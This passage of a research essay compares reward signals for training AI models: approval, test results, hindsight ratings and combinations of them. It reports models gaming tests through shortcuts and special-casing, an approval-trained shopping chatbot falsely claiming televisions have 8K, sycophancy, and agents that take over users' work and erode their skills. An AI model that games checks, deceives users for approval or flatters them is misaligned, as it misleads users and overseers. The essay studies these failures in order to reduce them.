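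They also argue that live users are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt at gaming becomes a bug report. This argument holds when the gaming leaves a trace, as the broken calls and missing edits did. Faulty code that users trust leaves none and is rewarded as a success.

### Tests that reject correct work

A model can also lose the reward after doing the task properly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those 138 were hard tasks, so the share can't be applied to the whole set, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty.

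In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description. A model could fix the fault completely and still fail because it chose a different name. In another task, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked for three.

Such tests reward models for supplying details they could not have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled when the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not. SWE-bench Verified is a test set, but developers build training tasks in much the same way, so similar flaws there would distort the reward.

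OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer set's tasks are also broken. Some tests are again too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while AI agents doing the same review named them in 4.1%.

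### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject code even if it passes sound tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review AI-written changes to three public projects, without telling them which changes came from AI. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary.

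METR adjusted the models' results for this. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke something else or failed to fix the fault. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share refused may be different now.

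Newer benchmarks try to build the maintainer's judgment into the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks for their own projects and list what they would insist on before accepting a change. A solution that misses any of these requirements scores zero. The requirements can cover whether the code works and whether it makes unnecessary changes to other files. Any tests the model writes must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there would not detect the fault.

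In one task, the model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had used the function, so a test of the output would pass this code. The maintainer would reject it, because if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

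When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Developers have released stronger models since. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells its own coding agent.

Mergeability, meaning whether a maintainer would accept a change, is still a judgment, but the person the AI helped doesn't make it. A mergeable change also spares reviewers some of the extra work that AI code can cause. But as a reward signal, mergeability would still have some of the weaknesses of approval. An AI model grades part of each FrontierCode solution for style and readability, and a model in training could learn what that grader scores highly.

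### Skills that the score leaves out

Even a perfect test of code written with AI would not show whether the programmer could later write code alone. The best-known evidence of this problem comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students practice problems. Some students could use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others had a tutor version with instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. The researchers later tested everyone without AI.

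| Grades compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | Harm largely avoided |

If a student without AI would have scored 50 both times, these averages correspond to 74 in practice and about 42 later with the ordinary chatbot. A reward based on practice grades would have correctly ranked the tutor version above the ordinary chatbot. But it would also have ranked the ordinary chatbot above no AI, even though that chatbot left students worse at mathematics.

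Working programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those who had used AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

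On average, participants' beliefs matched these results. Those without AI reported learning more, while those with AI found the tasks easier. Asking participants about learning would have revealed that they learned less with AI, which a reward for completed tasks would miss, so felt helpfulness is not always the less reliable signal. But this depends on the question, since asking about ease would have favoured the AI.

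In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48% of students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight after the session, compared with 85% of those who had not. Remembering a line is a narrow measure of skill, but the students who had used AI also scored lower on the study's full retention quiz, both that day and 48 hours later.

How much people have to give up to get help may matter as well. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when they had to give up less for it. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the difference.

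### An AI that takes over the work

A model rewarded for a joint score can raise it by doing the person's share of the work. The Overcooked agents described earlier learned to raise the team's score, and in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, they mostly ignored what their human partners offered.

Shen and Tamkin's study offers the closest parallel among programmers. The four people who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest group, at 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven others, who asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. A reward for finishing quickly would favour an assistant that encourages people to leave all the coding to it. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the gap in scores may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

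Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of decisions right, an AI alone gets 90%, and the two together get 85% because the person sometimes overrules good advice. A model trained on the joint score can raise that score to 90% by getting the person to accept all of its advice. That may be fine if only accuracy matters, but it is a poor outcome if the person is supposed to be learning the job or catching the AI's remaining errors.

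If help is measured against the user's current unaided performance, an AI can even look more helpful because the user has lost skill. In this example, an AI that takes over completely adds 20 points to the person's unaided 70%. If the person gets out of practice and falls to 60% alone, the AI adds 30 points, although it has not improved. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the person's later unaided work with that of people who never had the AI, as Bastani and colleagues did.

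### The case for checked results

Supporters of outcome rewards can point out that charm does not affect a test result. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models trained on true correctness misled people least, which supports their case.

A test is also easier to audit than a thumbs-up, because developers can read it, correct its faults and rerun it on old work. OpenAI's engineers could show which function name had caused correct solutions to fail. Developers can't rerun a user's reaction from last month, and the user may not know what prompted it.

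Some developers look for such faults before they use a test. FrontierCode's task writers tried to pass their own grading with deliberately wrong solutions, then checked that it accepted a correct solution unlike the original. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models cut the rate of shortcuts almost to zero, but also made the models worse at the original tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss but still allowed other shortcuts, including special-casing.

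Auditing takes a lot of work and still misses some gaming. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's first audit. The AI models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for shortcuts in other models' work caught 86–89% of them on short problems but only 42–65% in large projects. In its assessment of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as in those incidents, and that gaming becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

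## Which signal training should optimise

Developers can reward the user's approval, a measured result, or the judgement the user would make after seeing how the help turned out. All three are imperfect, and models can learn to game the first two. Combining them and limiting how much each one counts looks best, provided that the signals fail in different ways and developers keep checking ratings against results. Even a good combination doesn't settle what to do when a user knowingly prefers the assistant that achieves less.

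### Rewarding approval

Users sometimes want something that the score doesn't count. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained to maximise the score learn to make only onion soup. A player who dislikes onions may fetch tomatoes anyway, and the agent then spoils their plan. The paper argues that an assistive AI should adapt to the player. Rewarding the player's approval instead of the score could teach the agent to help with the tomatoes.

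A score also may not reflect how annoying a partner is. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) points out that people can make up for a poor AI partner by finishing the task themselves, which narrows the score gap between good and bad agents. This extra effort may go unnoticed unless somebody asks the player. In one kitchen, an agent trained with the paper's method scored no better than the same kind of agent trained without it, but players rated it more favourably.

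In most of that paper's comparisons, ratings and scores agreed. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a new Overcooked agent also beat a standard self-play agent on both score and preference in all but one kitchen. Nobody had trained these agents to win approval, though, so the results don't show that approval is a safe reward.

When users rate a chatbot straight after a conversation, they are partly predicting how well its help will turn out. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot before their television arrives is guessing whether the television will be good, and much of the information behind that guess came from the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising users' expectations, even when this leads them to buy the wrong thing.

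### Rating the help after seeing the outcome

Their remedy is to collect the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their main experiment, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper can't see the features of the three products on offer and has to ask a chatbot, which can. A large language model plays the shopper, and training proceeds as follows:

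1. The shopper questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or none.
2. The simulation reveals the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. The shopper compares this experience with another and says which was better.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answers that the shopper preferred.

The comparison version, ordinary training on immediate approval, leaves out step 2.

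Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each shopper actually did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a shopper who needs an 8K television pays $1,800 for one when the cheapest costs $1,500, the score is 0.83.

In one simulated test, a small model was trained on immediate approval. Its customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. When asked about 8K televisions, the approval-trained chatbot claimed that two of the three available had 8K, while the hindsight-trained one correctly answered that none did.

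The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of another pair of models. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it. Participants then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
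| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training lowered immediate ratings in the simulation but barely lowered them with real people. A company that compared the two chatbots by real users' immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference.

The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on how the chatbot described it. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution may still persuade the shopper to buy it, but it won't improve the simulated outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71. But consistent errors would be a problem. If the simulator always assumed that cheap laptops last for years, training would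 reward the chatbot for recommending them.

Hindsight also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a cut-off can hide. Suppose each step into the future matters γ times as much as the step before, and the benefit at any one step can vary by at most D. If the rater sees N steps ahead, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two models by at most:

γ^(N+1) × D ÷ (1 − γ)

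With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the largest possible difference between two models is 10. A rater who sees nothing beyond the starting point (N = 0) could miss up to 9 of that. Seeing 20 steps ahead reduces the most a rater could miss to 1.1, and seeing 50 steps ahead reduces it to less than 0.05. These figures count only what lies beyond the cut-off, not mistakes in the simulation. A television's resolution is clear on the first day, but a student's loss of skill may take weeks to show, and simulating weeks of someone's life is much harder than simulating a day.

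The shopping task also suited hindsight ratings unusually well, because each participant had a single requirement and the outcome plainly met it or didn't. In real conversations, users may never discover that an AI left them with a false belief. Hindsight ratings are most useful where the user will eventually find out what happened.

### Rewarding the result of a whole conversation

A measured result doesn't depend on what the user expects or later finds out. But if a developer scores each answer separately, the model has no reason to ask a useful question, because a question solves nothing by itself. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, address this by rewarding an answer for where the conversation goes next. For each candidate answer, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the training program scores the whole exchange:

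reward = task score − length penalty + engagement score

The task score might be the share of tests that a program passes. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, but never exceeds 1. An AI judge sets the engagement score between 0 and 1.

In one example, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The user corrected it, but the final version was still wrong. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its function passed every test. An AI judge that compared only the first replies rated the untrained model's reply more helpful, but the reward for the whole conversation was higher for the trained model's question.

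Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the same model without this training but instructed to ask questions. The task score below is similarity to an existing article for documents, pass rate for code, and accuracy for mathematics. All scores are out of 100.

| | Task score, untrained | Task score, trained | Interactivity, untrained | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
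| Documents | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
| Code | 11.0 | 13.0 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this was a gain of only two to four points because the starting scores were low. The model improved most on interactivity, the part of the reward closest to an opinion, where an AI judge's ratings rose by 14 to 30 points.

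In a further experiment, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the trained model, the untrained one, or the untrained one with instructions to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the plain untrained one, and people using the trained model spent 10.4% less time. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57% gave a rating of 9 or higher, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model.

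The study measured the time saving, but it relied on participants to rate the quality of their own documents, and those who had enjoyed the conversation may have been more generous. It also had no group writing without AI, so it can't show how much any of the assistants helped.

For documents, even the simulated measure is questionable, because an excellent article that looks nothing like the original would get a low reward. Anyone who trains on measured results has to choose a measure, and for open-ended work a poor one may be less informative than the user's opinion.

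Wu and colleagues' trained model also asked unnecessary questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. Cursor's Composer learned to ask unnecessary questions because that avoided a penalty. Wu and colleagues' model may have learned to do so because an AI judge rewarded it for being engaging.

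### Mixing signals and limiting each one

Wu and colleagues' reward already combines a result with an opinion, and it limits how much length and engagement can count. A model therefore can't earn an unlimited reward by being engaging, but a failed conversation can still score higher than a successful one. If a solved mathematics problem scores 1, a short, engaging conversation that fails can earn almost 1 (0 − 0 + 1), while a long, dull one that succeeds can earn 0 (1 − 1 + 0). The developer could prevent this by giving length and engagement less than half their present weight. FrontierCode uses a stricter rule, under which code that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

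A small calculation shows when mixing helps. Suppose a model divides one unit of effort between real help (h), polish that impresses users (p) and padding that raises the measured score (m), so that h + p + m = 1. The two signals are:

approval = 3√h + 2√p

measured score = 3√h + 2√m

The square roots mean that each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. If the developer rewards approval alone, padding earns nothing, so m = 0. At the best split, a little more effort must earn the same whether it goes into help or polish; otherwise the model could gain by moving some across. A little more effort on a term a√x adds a ÷ (2√x) per unit, so:

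3 ÷ (2√h) = 2 ÷ (2√p)

This gives p = 4h/9. Since h + p = 1, h = 9/13, or about 0.69. The same calculation applies to the measured score alone, with padding in place of polish.

If the developer adds the two signals, the reward is 6√h + 2√p + 2√m. The marginal gains are equal when p = m = h/9, so h + 2h/9 = 1 and h = 9/11, or about 0.82. Adding the signals reduces the incentive for polish and padding because each raises only one signal, while real help raises both.

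Mixing the two signals does not change the best split if both reward the same polish, because their sum is then 6√h + 4√p, which is twice the approval formula.

| Reward | Help | Polish | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Measured score alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Sum, different weaknesses | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sum, same weakness | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |

The weights also matter. If approval counts five times as much as the measured score, help falls from 0.82 to 0.76. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update, concluding that new signals, including one from thumbs-up clicks, had weakened its main reward.

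A developer should look for signals that miss different problems, not just for more signals. An AI judge of tone may add little to users' ratings, because a warm manner can raise both. Functional tests add more to programmers' approval, because they help catch code that looks right but doesn't run. Insecure code can still pass those tests and satisfy the programmer, so catching it requires a separate security check.

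Based on their study of eight Hanabi bots, Siu and colleagues propose a training reward that combines the score with measures such as the variety of a bot's moves and how often it makes plainly bad ones. They would use the correlations with people's ratings to guide the weights.

A reward for variety would need a limit, because an agent could otherwise raise its reward by playing more like RandomBot, which had the most varied moves and the worst ratings. Siu and colleagues add that people might want a partner in a factory to repeat exactly the same action. Even in a game as simple as Hanabi, no measure predicted ratings strongly, and they doubt that a general-purpose reward for good teamwork exists.

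Siu and colleagues also suggest training agents to avoid good moves that look bad, or explaining such moves to people beforehand. Avoiding them gives up some performance for trust, but explaining them could keep both if people have time to listen. Siu and colleagues did not train an agent on their proposed reward, so nobody knows whether people would like the result.

### Checking ratings against results

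A developer who uses ratings can periodically check whether they still reflect results by sampling rated conversations, independently determining which ones succeeded, and comparing the success rates of the high-rated and low-rated ones. Bodhwani and colleagues did this for customer service and found no difference.

Checking once whether ratings track utility isn't enough, because training can change whether they do from one version of a chatbot to the next. In the shopping experiment with real people, immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not for the approval-trained one. In the simulations, satisfaction rose steadily during approval training while utility fell, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have thought the chatbot was improving.

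A developer needs a sample of roughly 400 highly rated conversations to estimate their failure rate to within about five percentage points. It also makes sense to exclude the results used for this check from the reward. Otherwise the model may learn to game them too, and the check will no longer be independent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their aims

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. A model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the recommended reply is that the free plan may be enough. A model also should not agree to everything. It may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

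OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" means that OpenAI doesn't promise to ignore how long people spend with ChatGPT, and that someone has to judge which of that time does them good.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Later updates, up to August 2026, mostly concern teenagers and how models should handle false premises, and the notes mention no change to the aims above. In March 2026, the company also reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which can tempt users to send another message.

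These documents set out the behaviour OpenAI wants, not its exact training methods, so readers can't tell from them how much a thumbs-up counts in the reward today. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules and that training can accidentally teach the opposite. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between a developer's rules and its model's behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the rules. Such tests can reveal that a model is sycophantic even if users rate it highly.

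Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. According to a news article, *Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*, Claude should weigh what users want now against what may support their long-term well-being. That aim is closer to a hindsight rating than to a thumbs-up, but it is hard to turn into a reward. The Anthropic preference model described earlier did not filter out answers that undermined users' judgement.

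### When a user prefers the less effective assistant

OpenAI leaves most decisions to users. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is persuasive when users know what they are giving up. The Overcooked player who wants tomato soup has chosen a different goal, and a doctor may reasonably prefer a scribe that makes the day less tiring to one that saves more time.

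The shopper who bought the wrong television did not make an informed choice. The shopper wanted 8K resolution and believed the chatbot's false claim, so training that follows the shopper's preference would reward telling the truth about the television rather than the false claim. One way to tell these cases apart is to show users the measured result and ask again what they prefer. A programmer who learns that an assistant makes the work 19% slower, and still wants the assistant because the work feels easier, has made an informed choice.

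Even an informed choice may not be the user's alone to make. A doctor who chooses a decision aid that misses more errors puts patients at risk, and a programmer who enjoys producing code quickly may leave colleagues with more to review. In such cases, the hospital or employer has good reason to insist on the more effective tool.

Under OpenAI's rules, the business that builds a product on its models can overrule the user. In one example, a business sets up a maths tutor to give hints, and the tutor should keep giving them even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The student might well rate that answer badly, but the study by Bastani and colleagues supports the business's choice. In that study, a tutor designed to protect learning avoided most of the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused.

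OpenAI trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Competition may not protect learning, though, because students who choose their own tutor may pick the one that gives them the answers. A school that chooses for them can compare test results instead.

Settings let people with different preferences use the same model, but only if the settings work as described. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's default thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. People who wanted more careful answers could still select longer thinking. But the change accidentally shortened one of the longer settings too, and OpenAI took more than three weeks to restore it fully.

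There is a stronger case for letting people select a friendlier or faster assistant than for training every assistant on their preference, because a setting affects the person who chose it, while a training reward affects everyone who uses the model. OpenAI lets a model adjust its tone to suit the conversation, but says it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to, not because a user seems to enjoy being agreed with.
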